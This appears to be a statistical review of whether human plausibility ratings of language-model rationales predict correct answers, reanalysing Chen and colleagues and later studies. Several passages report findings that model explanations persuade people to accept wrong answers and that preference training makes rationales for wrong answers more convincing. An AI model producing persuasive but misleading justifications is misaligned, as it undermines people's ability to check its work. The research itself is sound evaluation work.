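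If the true correlation is 0.50 and a single judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation would be 0.50 × √0.40, or about 0.32. Averaging ratings from several judges increases reliability because independent errors partly cancel out. With m judges, reliability becomes mR/(1 + (m − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one judge. For three judges, reliability is 0.67 and the observed correlation rises to about 0.41. If Chen and colleagues had only one judge for each pair outside the shared examples, random errors would have weakened their measured correlation more than if they had averaged ratings from several judges.

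Alpha with interval differences is a reasonable estimate of one judge's reliability. Chen and colleagues' figures can't go directly into the formula because they are values of Randolph's kappa, which ignores how much the rationales differ from each other and so isn't a reasonable estimate of that reliability.

Random errors in judges' verdicts also shrink differences between percentages. In the earlier example with 100 questions, judges found 60% of the rationales for correct answers plausible and 30% of those for wrong answers. If a fifth of their verdicts were reversed at random, these figures would become 56% and 38%, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 18. Errors in the gold labels, a particular concern for ECQA, shrink such gaps further.

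Low agreement between judges is not enough reason to dismiss a link that a study finds. If the judges' errors are random and independent, the true link is stronger than the observed one.

But judges can also make the same errors. If all three judges miss that the couch rationale fits "bed" equally well, they will all say "yes", and agreement will be perfect. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, reading an argument for a wrong answer raised judges' average rating of that answer by almost half a point on a five-point scale. If such a shift affected every judge and every item equally, interval alpha wouldn't change.

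Errors that judges share can make the link between plausibility and correctness look weaker or stronger. If all the judges accept the same false premises, rationales for wrong answers will get higher ratings than they deserve. If they all mark down rationales for answers they think are wrong, they will probably agree more and the link will look stronger. Three students with similar training may share more of these tendencies than three strangers would, so good agreement between them is only weak evidence that their ratings are accurate.

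### Careless judges or real differences of opinion

Chen and colleagues think the low to moderate agreement between their judges reflects the subjectivity of the task. They may be right, but careless judging could have produced the same coefficients.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection* notes that the usual practice of resolving disagreement by majority vote assumes that each item has a single right label.

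*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that a study of human opinion should collect varied, subjective ratings, so disagreement between judges of explanations is not a problem to fix. Its judges had weighted kappas (a version of kappa that counts near misses as less serious disagreements) of 0.30 for an explanation's usefulness and 0.33 for its consistency, values that people usually take as a sign of poor data.

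Preparing judges better can greatly increase their agreement. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, first used crowdworkers to rate how informative and clear human-written explanations were. The crowdworkers all had at least 5,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 98%, but alpha was only 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and tested them before they started. Alpha rose to 0.721, so the explanations were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. The crowdworkers may have been careless, or they may have been conscientious but applied different standards, since the training also taught the students a common standard.

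The most direct way to tell real disagreement from carelessness is to have the same judges rate some of the same rationales again after a delay. Judges with settled opinions will mostly repeat their ratings, even where they disagree with each other, while careless judges will often contradict themselves.

Researchers can also ask judges for their reasons. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), judges explained their ratings of answers to questions about articles, and an independent expert checked 630 of their explanations. The expert found 74% to 94% of the explanations sound, depending on the judge. Some of the others came from different readings of the question or the article. In other cases, judges wrote what they thought was the correct answer instead of criticizing the one they were rating.

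A third option is to let judges review their disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, compatible answers and differences of interpretation. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

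Repeating a study with new judges can show whether the average ratings are dependable, but it can't separate carelessness from differences of opinion, since both make individual ratings vary. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) defines a version of kappa for repeated studies that compares each rating only with ratings from the other group. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had a second group judge their SNLI test explanations, it unanimously accepted 171 of 1,250, close to the first group's 181. These totals don't show whether both groups accepted the same explanations.

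Crowdworkers from the same marketplace judged GPT-3's rationales in FEB, with a kappa of 0.73 on ComVE and 0.12 on ECQA. General carelessness would probably have lowered both, so the low agreement on ECQA more likely comes from something about that task. Possible causes are questions with several reasonable answers and the lack of a label check for judges.

If judges really differ, researchers should also separately compare each judge's ratings with the correctness of the answers. A judge who asks whether a rationale would fit another option equally well may be much better at spotting wrong answers than one who doesn't, and averaging their ratings would hide the difference.

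## The direct test on four tasks and how to read its numbers

Chen and colleagues published their human study in December 2023 as groundwork for a method that trains a model on its own plausible rationales. The method makes sense only if plausible rationales tend to accompany correct answers, so they checked this before training the model.

For each of the four FEB tasks, they trained UnifiedQA-3B on 48 examples and had it answer and explain 350 test questions. They did this for 60 different splits of the data, or "episodes", starting from the original model each time. Each task therefore produced 60 slightly different models and 21,000 rationale-answer pairs. They drew 350 pairs at random for the judges.

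The table below shows the percentage of answers that were correct in each group.

| Task | Rationale plausible | Rationale not plausible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8 | 78.9 | 17.9 |
| SBIC | 91.8 | 56.4 | 35.4 |
| E-SNLI | 93.8 | 88.9 | 4.9 |
| ECQA | 77.2 | 47.6 | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that plausible rationales are "much more likely" to accompany correct answers on all four tasks, and they call plausibility a strong signal of correctness. That is fair for three of the tasks, but on E-SNLI the difference is less than 5 points, and nearly nine in ten answers with implausible rationales were correct.

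They add that their results agree with those of Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, who found a strong association between the labels and rationales of self-rationalizing models. But that association means that a model's label and rationale depend on each other, and it could be just as strong when the label is wrong.

The pairs came from 60 models per task, so a link could also arise if some models were worse than others at both answering and explaining. This probably explains very little of the link here, because the models' accuracies on a given task had a standard deviation of only about 2 to 4 points, too small to produce differences of 18 to 35 points.

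### How many pairs the percentages describe

Judges probably rated 350 pairs for each task. If 350 were the total for all four tasks, each would have 87 or 88 pairs, and no whole-number counts from a sample of that size would give the two ECQA percentages.

Judging from the percentages, a third possibility is that they describe 100 pairs per task. The counts below are the only ones adding up to 100 that reproduce every published percentage.

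| Task | Plausible, correct | Plausible, wrong | Not plausible, correct | Not plausible, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 60 | 2 | 30 | 8 |
| SBIC | 56 | 5 | 22 | 17 |
| E-SNLI | 60 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| ECQA | 61 | 18 | 10 | 11 |

Two arbitrary percentages with one decimal place have roughly a one in six chance of fitting a total of 100. The chance that all four tasks would fit by accident is therefore less than one in a thousand. A total of 350 also fits, but that is weak evidence because 350 fits almost any two percentages.

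The published percentages may describe only the 100 shared examples that all three judges rated. If so, each verdict is an average of three ratings, but there are very few wrong answers. With 350 pairs, the model's usual accuracy would give about 39 wrong answers on ComVE and 44 on E-SNLI, while the reconstructed counts are 10 and 8.

### Measures of the link

On ComVE, 60 of the 62 answers with plausible rationales were correct (97%), but only 60 of the 90 correct answers had plausible rationales (67%). A reader using a rationale to judge whether an answer is correct wants the first percentage, which depends on how often the model is right as well as on the ratings.

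To separate the two, let A be the base rate, H the share of correct answers with plausible rationales, and F the share of wrong answers with plausible rationales. The overall share of plausible rationales is S = AH + (1 − A)F. The usual measures are then:

- Chance of being correct given a plausible rationale: AH / S.
- Chance of being correct given an implausible rationale: A(1 − H) / (1 − S).
- Gain over the base rate: AH / S − A.
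- Likelihood ratio: H / F.
- Phi coefficient: φ = (H − F) × √(A(1 − A) / (S(1 − S))).
- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The likelihood ratio, H / F, is the factor by which a plausible rationale multiplies the odds that the answer is right. Those odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the rationale's plausibility carries no information about whether the answer is right.

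Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if plausibility and correctness are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The formula includes the model's accuracy, A, so phi can change even when H and F stay the same.

Discriminability and the criterion come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the theory assumes that each rationale strikes the judge as more or less convincing, and that the judge calls it plausible if it is convincing enough to pass a threshold. It also assumes that rationales for correct answers and rationales for wrong answers each form a bell curve on this scale. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.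 It is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, show why it helps to measure discriminability and criterion separately. They had 14 AI models accept or reject answers to questions about images. Adding a plain explanation mostly made the models more willing to accept any answer. On average, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The average criterion fell by 0.39, while average discriminability barely changed. The drop in rejected wrong answers, taken alone, would have suggested that the models had become worse at spotting errors.

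Those judges assessed the answers, whereas Chen and colleagues' judges rated the rationales. A low d′ for rationale ratings could mean that the judges were poor at spotting bad rationales, or that the model wrote good rationales for wrong answers.

### An invented example

Suppose judges find 60% of the rationales for correct answers plausible and 20% of those for wrong answers. These figures are made up. The table shows what follows for two models, one that is right 89% of the time and one that is right 66% of the time.

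| | 89% accuracy | 66% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when plausible | 96% | 85% |
| Correct when not plausible | 80% | 49% |
| Gain over the base rate | 7 points | 19 points |
| Phi | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | 0.29 |

We can check the 89% column with 1,000 answers, of which 890 are correct and 110 wrong. Judges find the rationale plausible for 534 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. So 534 of the 556 answers with plausible rationales are correct, or 96%. Of the 444 answers with implausible rationales, 356 are correct, or 80%.

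The ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well in both columns, but the top row alone makes plausibility look like a better guide for the more accurate model, and phi alone makes it look like a worse one. The top row is higher at 89% accuracy because most answers are correct to begin with. Phi is lower because few answers are wrong, which leaves less variation in correctness for the ratings to track.

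If the judges were more lenient, their approval would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and their disapproval would be stronger evidence that it is wrong. Suppose they found 85% of the rationales for correct answers plausible. At the same d′, they would also accept about 48% of those for wrong answers. At 66% accuracy, the chance that an answer is correct would then fall from 85% to 78% when its rationale is judged plausible, and from 49% to 36% when it is judged implausible.

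Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give a similar warning about accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer without reading it will also be right 90% of the time. They therefore measure whether justifications help people spot errors with a score that gives the wrong answers, however few, the same total weight as the correct ones.

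### Comparing the four tasks with their base rates

The obvious base rate for each task is the model's average accuracy over all 60 episodes. The table below compares it with the accuracy in the reconstructed sample of 100 pairs.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Gain over it when plausible | Accuracy in the sample | Gain over it when plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 89.0 | 7.8 | 90 | 6.8 |
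| SBIC | 71.7 | 20.1 | 78 | 13.8 |
| E-SNLI | 87.4 | 6.4 | 92 | 1.8 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 11.3 | 71 | 6.2 |

On E-SNLI, the judges' sample must have contained a higher proportion of correct answers than the model usually gives. The two parts of the sample had accuracies of 88.9% and 93.8%, so the accuracy of the whole sample must lie between them, above the model's 87.4%. The model's accuracy is therefore the wrong base rate for the rated pairs.

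Chance could easily explain this. A random sample of 100 answers from a model with 87.4% accuracy would have 92 or more correct about one time in ten. The 87.4% may also belong to a different model. Chen and colleagues report using UnifiedQA for all their experiments, but their E-SNLI figure is identical to the one Marasović and colleagues obtained with T5-3B.

A plausible rationale was stronger evidence of a correct answer on SBIC than on E-SNLI. On E-SNLI, 94% of answers with plausible rationales were correct, but so were 92% of all answers in the sample, so knowing that a rationale was plausible added less than 2 points. On SBIC, 92% of answers with plausible rationales were correct, 14 points above the rate for all SBIC answers in the sample.

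The counts also give the measures that don't depend directly on the base rate, along with phi.

| Task | Plausible among correct (H) | Plausible among wrong (F) | Likelihood ratio | Phi | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67% | 20% | 3.3 | 0.29 | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| SBIC | 72% | 23% | 3.2 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.09 |
| E-SNLI | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| ECQA | 86% | 62% | 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.77 | −0.69 |

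ComVE and SBIC are a real case much like the invented one. Their likelihood ratios and d′ are almost the same, but phi is 0.29 on ComVE and 0.42 on SBIC, mainly because the model made fewer errors on ComVE. Someone who compared only the correlations would wrongly conclude that plausibility was more informative on SBIC.

ComVE and ECQA show the reverse. Their phi values are nearly equal, but a plausible rationale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.3 on ComVE and by only 1.4 on ECQA. The ECQA judges found 62% of the rationales for wrong answers plausible, so the couch rationale was not unusual. Their implausible ratings were more informative, since 11 of the 21 answers that received them were wrong.

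To compare the tasks at equal accuracy, we can imagine a model that is right half the time on each, with H and F unchanged. A plausible rationale would then raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 77% on ComVE, 76% on SBIC, 57% on E-SNLI and 58% on ECQA. In practice, H and F would probably change, because a less accurate model might write different rationales.

A reader who accepted only answers whose rationales were rated plausible would reject 8 of the 10 wrong answers on ComVE, but also 30 correct ones. On E-SNLI, the same rule would reject 4 wrong answers and 32 correct ones. The table compares this rule with accepting every answer.

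| Task | Right decisions if the reader accepts only plausible pairs | Right decisions if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 68 | 90 |
| SBIC | 73 | 78 |
| E-SNLI | 64 | 92 |
| ECQA | 72 | 71 |

The rule does better than ignoring the ratings only on ECQA, and only by one decision in 100. The ratings could still help people choose which answers to recheck. On SBIC, 44% of the answers with implausible rationales were wrong, compared with 22% of all answers, so rechecking only the answers with implausible rationales would find twice as many errors per answer checked as rechecking at random. On E-SNLI, the share of rechecked answers found to be wrong would rise only from 8% to 11%.

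### Limits of the study

Chen and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, confidence interval or significance test for the link between plausibility and correctness. These can be calculated from the reconstructed counts, but the uncertainty is large because there are so few wrong answers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals (by Newcombe's method) for the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible pairs, and p-values from Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts.

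| Task | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 17.9 | 5 to 33 | 0.006 |
| SBIC | 35.4 | 18 to 52 | below 0.001 |
| E-SNLI | 4.9 | −6 to 20 | 0.45 |
| ECQA | 29.6 | 7 to 50 | 0.01 |

There is good evidence of a link between a rationale's plausibility and the answer's correctness on ComVE, SBIC and ECQA, though the size of the link is uncertain. On E-SNLI there may be no link. The E-SNLI result would not be statistically significant even if the same percentages came from 350 pairs.

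The samples are too small to rank the tasks. The standard error of d′ is almost 0.5 on both ComVE and E-SNLI, so the difference between their d′ values, 1.27 and 0.39, could be due to chance. On ComVE, if judges had found two more of the ten rationales for wrong answers plausible, F would have doubled to 40% and the likelihood ratio would have halved to 1.7.

The judges' leniency also limits how far the percentages apply to other studies. They found 86% of the rationales for correct ECQA answers plausible. In FEB, rationales from the same kind of model, also for correct ECQA answers, averaged 34.2 out of 100. The same judges could not have produced both results, because if 86% of rationales score above the midpoint of 50, the average is at least 43. The human-written rationales in FEB may have made its judges stricter. Stricter judges would have approved fewer rationales in Chen and colleagues'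 study, and their approval might have been better evidence that an answer was correct.

Chen and colleagues also don't collect ratings of the answer alone, so their results can't show how much the rationale adds to what the judge already thinks of the answer. A judge who already knows that Danny was probably in bed doesn't need the rationale to doubt "couch". Zhu and colleagues have raters judge some answers without a justification, and then measure separately how well justifications work for answers that raters would have judged correctly anyway and for answers they would have misjudged.

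Finally, the study covers one small model with very little training on each task, and its mistakes may be easier to spot than a better model's. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions, with other language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to give the justifications that were least useful for judging correctness, and this shortfall was mostly on wrong answers.

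They also followed the model Tulu 3.1-8B through its training. On school arithmetic problems, they looked at wrong answers that raters had accepted when shown the answer alone. Raters caught 71.7% of these errors when given justifications from an early version of the model, and 60.2% when given justifications from a version trained on preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error. If that is right, F would tend to rise as models improve, and a plausible rationale would become weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

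### Later studies

No one appears to have repeated the study with a newer model, using graded human ratings of rationales for both right and wrong answers. Several later studies address closely related questions.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of versions of two models to label pairs of texts and explain the labels, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. Versions with more accurate labels also got higher acceptability scores for their explanations. A program trained on human verdicts produced these scores, and it matched human ratings better than three alternatives did.

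This link holds across models, but it need not hold among a single model's answers. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and gives plausible rationales for 80% of its answers, while another is right 60% of the time and gives plausible rationales for 50%. The more accurate model gives plausible rationales more often. Yet within each model, the rationales for wrong answers could be plausible just as often as those for correct ones, in which case plausibility would not help a reader tell which answers are correct.

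*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) asked participants to read models' default explanations and rate their confidence that the answer itself was correct. It measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for pure guessing. Participants reached 59% to 60%, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4. The models' own confidence reached 75% to 78%, so it contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

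In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to give the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave no explanation.

The closest later test is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026). They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and was paid a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers chose participants who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

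Each of five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers and accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.16. Another group saw each answer with an explanation arguing for it, which a second model had written afterwards. This group accepted 74.0% of the correct answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.44. The criterion was −0.18 for the group that saw only answers and −0.42 for the group that also saw explanations.

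Palod and colleagues describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative. The fall in the criterion supports the claim that they are persuasive. It is less certain that they are uninformative, because acceptance rose by 14 points for correct answers and by only 4 for wrong ones. With about 100 answers of each kind in each group, chance could have produced the increase in d′ or hidden a larger one. Palod and colleagues also say that only explanations arguing both for and against the answer really helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Measured by d′, those explanations did no better than the model's raw reasoning (0.54 and 0.57).

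Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. This is not quite a plausibility rating, but it is a human verdict on the explanation of both right and wrong answers. The published percentages can be turned back into counts:

| Type of explanation | Answer correct when rated helpful | Answer correct when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 84 of 166 (51%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
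| Model's raw reasoning | 62 of 113 (55%) | 38 of 87 (44%) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66 of 128 (52%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Arguments for and against | 73 of 139 (53%) | 23 of 53 (43%) |

The base rate was 50% by design, so a helpful rating added between 1 and 5 percentage points. The likelihood ratio for explanations that argued for the answer was 1.02, compared with 3.3 on ComVE and 1.4 on ECQA in Chen and colleagues' study. The two studies asked participants different questions and used different models and problems. These participants were also less able to check the material than Chen and colleagues' judges, which probably matters a great deal. Almost anyone can tell that a person can't drive a computer, but few of these participants could check a physics solution.

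## Evidence from judges who checked the rationale for errors

Someone rating plausibility can approve a rationale without checking its facts. Several studies have instead asked people to look for errors, such as false statements or steps that don't follow. These judges had the source text, medical training or a worked solution. Their verdicts show how much a careful reader can learn about an answer from its rationale, and which kinds of flaw matter most.

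### Reading questions with the passage at hand

Ye and Durrett separately checked whether each rationale was true to the input (factuality) and whether the answer followed from the rationale (consistency). They used three datasets with 250 test questions each.

Each passage in their synthetic dataset has eight short sentences. In one passage, Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student, and there are three similar pairs of facts about other people. The question is who hangs out with a student. The model has to combine two facts to answer, because someone else in the passage hangs out with a plumber and another person agrees with a student. The models' rationales nearly always followed one pattern, as in "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle", so they could be judged by simple rules. A rationale was factual if both its statements appeared word for word in the passage.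 It was consistent if the statements were linked through the same person, used the verb and occupation from the question, and led to the model's answer.

Each question in Adversarial HotpotQA requires facts from two paragraphs, which are shown alongside two altered paragraphs that may mislead the model. The earlier examples about the manga and about Atzerodt and Johnson come from this dataset. Ye and Durrett ran GPT-3 on 1,000 of the questions, then picked 125 that it answered correctly and 125 that it got wrong. They marked the answers and rationales themselves. On 100 examples they both marked, Cohen's kappa (kappa for two judges) was 0.85 for factuality and 0.84 for the correctness of the answers. These values are high, probably because people agree more easily on whether a statement matches a passage than on whether it is convincing.

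On E-SNLI, they marked only consistency, because the rationales often rely on common sense that the input can't confirm or refute.

The paper gives percentages, but we can turn them back into counts. Let A be the share of correct answers, T the share of factual rationales, and M the share of pairs where the two verdicts match, meaning that the answer is correct and the rationale factual, or neither. The share of pairs with both a correct answer and a factual rationale is then:

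(A + T + M − 1) / 2

When OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote its rationale before its answer on Adversarial HotpotQA, these shares were 62.0%, 79.6% and 80.0%. The formula gives 60.8%, or 152 of the 250 pairs. The same method works for consistency.

| Rationale | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 152 | 47 | 76% |
| Not factual | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| Consistent | 152 | 76 | 67% |
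| Not consistent | 3 | 19 | 14% |

Nearly all the correct answers had factual rationales, and just as many had consistent ones. Of the 95 wrong answers, 47 had factual rationales and 76 had consistent ones. A factual rationale therefore doubled the odds that the answer was correct, while a consistent one raised them by only about a quarter. A false statement in the rationale was nearly conclusive evidence that the answer was wrong.

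These percentages depend on the mix of questions, half of which the researchers chose because GPT-3 had failed on them. If the checks worked equally well on a model that was right 90% of the time, 95% of its answers with factual rationales would be correct, as would 26% of its answers with nonfactual rationales.

The next table gives the share of correct answers in each group for all of InstructGPT's results, with the number of pairs in brackets.

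| Dataset and order | Factual | Not factual | Consistent | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial HotpotQA, rationale first | 76% (199) | 6% (51) | 67% (228) | 14% (22) |
| Adversarial HotpotQA, answer first | 73% (173) | 12% (77) | 63% (205) | 13% (45) |
| Synthetic, rationale first | 67% (182) | 35% (68) | 71% (162) | 35% (88) |
| Synthetic, answer first | 93% (129) | 14% (121) | 56% (238) | 25% (12) |
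| E-SNLI, answer first | not marked | not marked | 62% (247) | 1 or 2 correct (3) |

On E-SNLI, 98.8% of the rationales were consistent, so consistency could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. (The published percentages for this row are slightly off, since they imply 153.5 correct answers with consistent rationales.)

The synthetic questions with the rationale first are an exception to the general pattern: consistency matched correctness on 68.8% of pairs, while factuality matched it on 66.5%. The gap was larger for Meta's OPT model, at 58.8% for consistency and 45.6% for factuality. Both models sometimes copied two true sentences that didn't connect to each other, and at least 30% of OPT's rationales were factual but inconsistent.

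However, the figures behind both exceptions conflict with the scoring rules. Only one person in each passage of this dataset fits the question, so a rationale that is both factual and consistent must lead to the correct answer. A factual rationale for a wrong answer must therefore be inconsistent. Yet InstructGPT's percentages imply 60 wrong answers with factual rationales and only 57 with inconsistent ones, and the discrepancy for OPT is larger. The small gap for InstructGPT could easily be an error.

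### Why truth predicted more than support

Ye and Durrett's results suggest that whether a rationale is true (its factuality) is a better indicator of a correct answer than whether it supports the answer (its consistency). Plausibility is closer to consistency than to factuality.

A likely reason is that a model can support almost any answer if it is free to invent facts. One question asked for the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork for the single "Crestfallen". InstructGPT answered "Croatian" and explained that the artwork was by Yelena Yemchuk, a Croatian photographer. The explanation supports the answer, but the passage describes Yemchuk as Ukrainian. Rationales usually support the answer whether it is right or wrong, so checking for support does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

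But checking the facts largely answers the question. A judge who looks up Yemchuk's nationality has found the answer and can assess the model's answer without the rationale. The rationale mainly helps by showing the judge which sentences to check. A reader without the passage can still assess whether the rationale supports the answer, but learns much less from doing so.

A rationale can also be both factual and consistent when the answer is wrong, as the couch rationale was. On Adversarial HotpotQA with the rationale first, 47 of the 95 wrong answers had factual rationales, and at most 19 of those rationales were inconsistent, so at least 28 wrong answers had a rationale that was both factual and consistent. Between 76% and 84% of the rationales that were both factual and consistent came with a correct answer.

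These models are now outdated, but even for the best of them, text-davinci-002, the factuality of a rationale helped indicate whether the answer was correct. When the model answered before explaining on the synthetic questions, about 39 of its 46 wrong answers had nonfactual rationales, compared with about 3 of its 204 correct answers. Ye and Durrett also used word overlap between the rationale and the passage as a rough automatic substitute for the human check.

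### Diagnoses checked by physicians

Readers of a medical rationale often have no passage that settles whether it is correct, so they have to rely on expertise. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, tested whether physicians could find errors in rationales from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 answered questions from the US medical licensing exam with the answer options removed.

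The prompt told GPT-4 to list possible diagnoses and then narrow them down. In one of its worked examples, a woman suddenly becomes short of breath after hip surgery. The rationale lists six possible causes and settles on a fat embolism (fat blocking blood vessels) because she has tiny red spots on her skin.

Two physicians checked GPT-4's first 100 rationales for false logic and medical inaccuracies. They couldn't see the question, the right answer or the grade its answer received. They found errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct ones.

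How likely an answer is to be wrong when its rationale contains an error depends on how many of the 100 answers were correct, which the paper doesn't state. GPT-4 got 78% of the full set of 498 questions right with this prompt. If its accuracy was the same on these 100, the counts would be roughly as follows.

| Physicians' verdict on the rationale | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Share correct |
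|---|---|---|---|
| Found an error | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| Found no error | 64 | 8 | 89% |

An answer with a flagged rationale was about as likely to be right as wrong. The sample can't have had 22 wrong answers, because no whole number divided by 22 rounds to 65%, but 17 or 23 would fit. With 23, the results would be almost the same as in the table. With 17, the shares of correct answers would be 58% and 92%.

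Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.82 inaccuracies in rationales for wrong answers and 0.11 in those for correct ones. The 0.11 conflicts with the finding that 18% of the rationales for correct answers had at least one inaccuracy, which would make the average at least 0.18. If the average is right and the 18% is wrong, at most 11% of those rationales contained an inaccuracy, and errors were a better sign of a wrong answer than the table suggests.

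Hiding the question made this a stricter test of the rationale than Ye and Durrett's, because the physicians couldn't solve the case from the question and compare answers. They could still partly judge the diagnosis, because a rationale repeats many of the patient's symptoms. Both physicians were also among the four who graded GPT-4's answers, so they may have recognized some cases. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed about the rationales.

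The value of such checks also depends on who makes them. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* compared physicians with a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, across nine specialties. Physicians found more flaws in the model's rationales in the specialties where they answered the questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Nine specialties is a small sample, and the model may have made more mistakes in some of them than in others. But if the pattern holds, people who can't answer a question themselves are the worst at finding flaws in a rationale, even though they have the most to gain from one.

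### High reasoning scores with poor answers

Other medical studies graded the quality of the reasoning instead of just recording errors. In some of them, the reasoning scored well but the answers were mediocre.

*Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 read 186 hospital progress notes, suggested diagnoses and explained them. The model's median score was 0.933 for reasoning and 0.667 for diagnostic accuracy.

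The 93% for reasoning and 67% for diagnoses are each the sum of three average ratings on five-point scales, divided by 15, so they aren't the percentages of reasoning and diagnoses that were correct. The diagnostic score covers whether diagnoses were plausible (here, neither invented nor potentially harmful), how specific they were, and whether any were missing. A list could lose points for being vague or incomplete even if everything on it was right. The reasoning score covers errors of comprehension, recall and logic in each sentence, and ChatGPT lost no points for diagnoses it failed to explain.

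The separate ratings show a much smaller gap. Judges considered 76% of the 768 diagnoses plausible and found little or no evidence of incorrect reasoning steps in 74% of the 828 sentences. Explanations averaged between four and five sentences, so many probably contained a doubtful step despite the high median score. Croxford and colleagues don't report whether notes with better reasoning scores also had better diagnoses.

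Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning with correctness in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. They tested twelve models on 500 difficult medical questions they had assembled. Medical experts identified the steps needed to reach the correct answer, and each rationale was scored by the share of those steps it included. The correlation between this score and the correctness of the answer was moderate, averaging 0.436. This is probably the average of a separate correlation for each model.

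Across models, however, higher-scoring rationales sometimes came with less accurate answers. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, with 69.2% of its answers correct, but its rationales scored lower than those of Google's much smaller MedGemma-27B. MedGemma's rationales contained 75.9% of the necessary steps on average, the highest score of the twelve models, but only 38.4% of its answers were correct.

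Part of the explanation is that the score measures the share of necessary steps that a rationale includes. A rationale that includes four of five necessary steps and gets the last one wrong scores 0.8, although its answer may be wrong. False statements outside the necessary steps don't lower the score. A short rationale that skips obvious steps scores poorly even if everything in it is true. Zhou and colleagues also extracted the answers with fixed text patterns and counted only exact matches, so a model that phrased its answers unusually could have lost credit for correct ones.

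Readers may get some help from features such as length, which they can judge without medical knowledge. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, found few mistakes in the model's reasoning overall, but its longer outputs were more often wrong. A long output may only mean that the question was hard, but that would still be a reason to check the answer.

### Correct answers from faulty steps in mathematics and physics

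Mathematics allows the strictest check, because experts can go through a solution line by line. A valid argument from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer, but a faulty argument can still reach the right one. The more often that happens, the less reliably an error in the rationale indicates a wrong answer.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B attempt 146 competition mathematics problems that ask for a specific answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The models answered 117 problems correctly, but only 58 of those solutions were sound. The table below is calculated from the published percentages.

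| Reasoning | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 58 | 0 |
| Unsound | 59 | 29 |

Half of the correct answers came with unsound reasoning. Answers with unsound reasoning were still correct 67% of the time, not far below the overall accuracy of 80%. On Adversarial HotpotQA, by contrast, the chance that an answer was correct fell from 62% to 6% when judges found its rationale nonfactual.

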